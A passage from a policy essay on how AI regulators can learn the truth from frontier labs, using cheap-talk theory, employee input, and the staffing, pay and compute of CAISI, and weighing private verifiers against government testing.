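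Two labs that both want a lighter rule illustrate the first result. If one slightly understates a hazard, the other has no reason to correct it, because the understatement benefits both. An adviser who wanted a heavier rule would object. Adding more such labs to a consultation may therefore make the evidence look broader without making it more reliable.

Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) gives a more hopeful result for rules with several parts. Suppose one lab makes its money from public releases and wants light testing before release, but agrees with the regulator about internal use. A second lab uses its best models internally and wants light rules there, but agrees with the regulator about release. The regulator should ask each lab about the part on which they agree. Neither lab then has a reason to mislead the regulator, however strongly it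 feels about the other part. Battaglini showed that a regulator can generally learn the whole truth this way as long as the experts' biases point in different directions. The method fails if both labs want lighter rules on both parts in the same proportion.

Frontier labs have some conflicting interests. A lab that sells access to a closed model may want tougher rules for models that anyone can download, and the developers of those downloadable models will disagree. But the labs share many aims, such as lower liability and a single national rule, and they deal with each other and with the White House often enough to coordinate.

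A bigger obstacle is that both models assume the advisers know the same facts. Google DeepMind can tell a drafter that a proposed test is easy to cheat, but it can't contradict Anthropic's account of its own unreleased model. Safety campaigners have the opposite bias from the labs but less information. In a September letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards, ARI (2026) and other groups said that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

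Employees may be the best substitute, since colleagues at one lab can know the same facts and want different rules. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A drafter could confidentially ask a lab's policy team and its worried researchers the same questions, and look into any differences. Researchers have biases too, and a few may exaggerate a danger they feel strongly about, but it is useful here that their bias opposes the policy team's.

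### Staff, pay and computing

The most direct way to learn the truth more often is to employ people who can find it. In the first example, raising the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 60% saves 0.56. If the units are billions of dollars, that is $560 million over five years. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, or $500 million over the same period.

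That budget would be small beside the labs'. A company in FRONTIER's top tier spends at least $10 billion on development over three years, or about 33 times that budget each year. But a regulator can examine models without building them. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Keeping a team of that size in each of five labs all year would take 12 or 13 people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost a little over $6 million.

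Recruiting these staff would be harder than funding their positions. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional federal staff, stops a little below $200,000 a year, and good AI researchers can earn many times that at a lab. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than this scale allows. Higher pay would help most with people who want to do public work but can't afford such a large pay cut. Many of those hired will have worked at a lab, so the regulator also needs rules on shareholdings and on how soon staff may return to a lab.

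Evaluators also need computing power. If each run cost $500, running 200 long tasks ten times each would cost $1 million per model, far less than training one. Suitable tests are scarcer than computing power. METR lacked tasks long enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview properly, and a bigger computing budget would not have supplied them.

Congress has not settled who would do this work. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER gave the main duties to the new Under Secretary instead, and none of the nine sections in the sponsor's summary authorises money for that office. An agency with no staff and 180 days to write three sets of rules would have to rely on outside experts, most likely from the companies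 it was about to regulate. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their own successors, which would give officials their own record to compare with the figures that labs choose to publish.

Supporters of private verification think the government should rely on private expertise rather than build its own. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet." King expects competition among licensed verifiers to attract good people and improve their methods. Private firms can hire faster and pay more than the government. But King also expects labs to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or expensive, and a thorough verifier may well be both. The Gujarat auditors faced the same pressure when the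 plants could choose their own auditors.

King answers that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is biased or shoddy. To do that fairly, the department would need staff who can repeat part of an assessment on the same model and explain to a court what the verifier missed.
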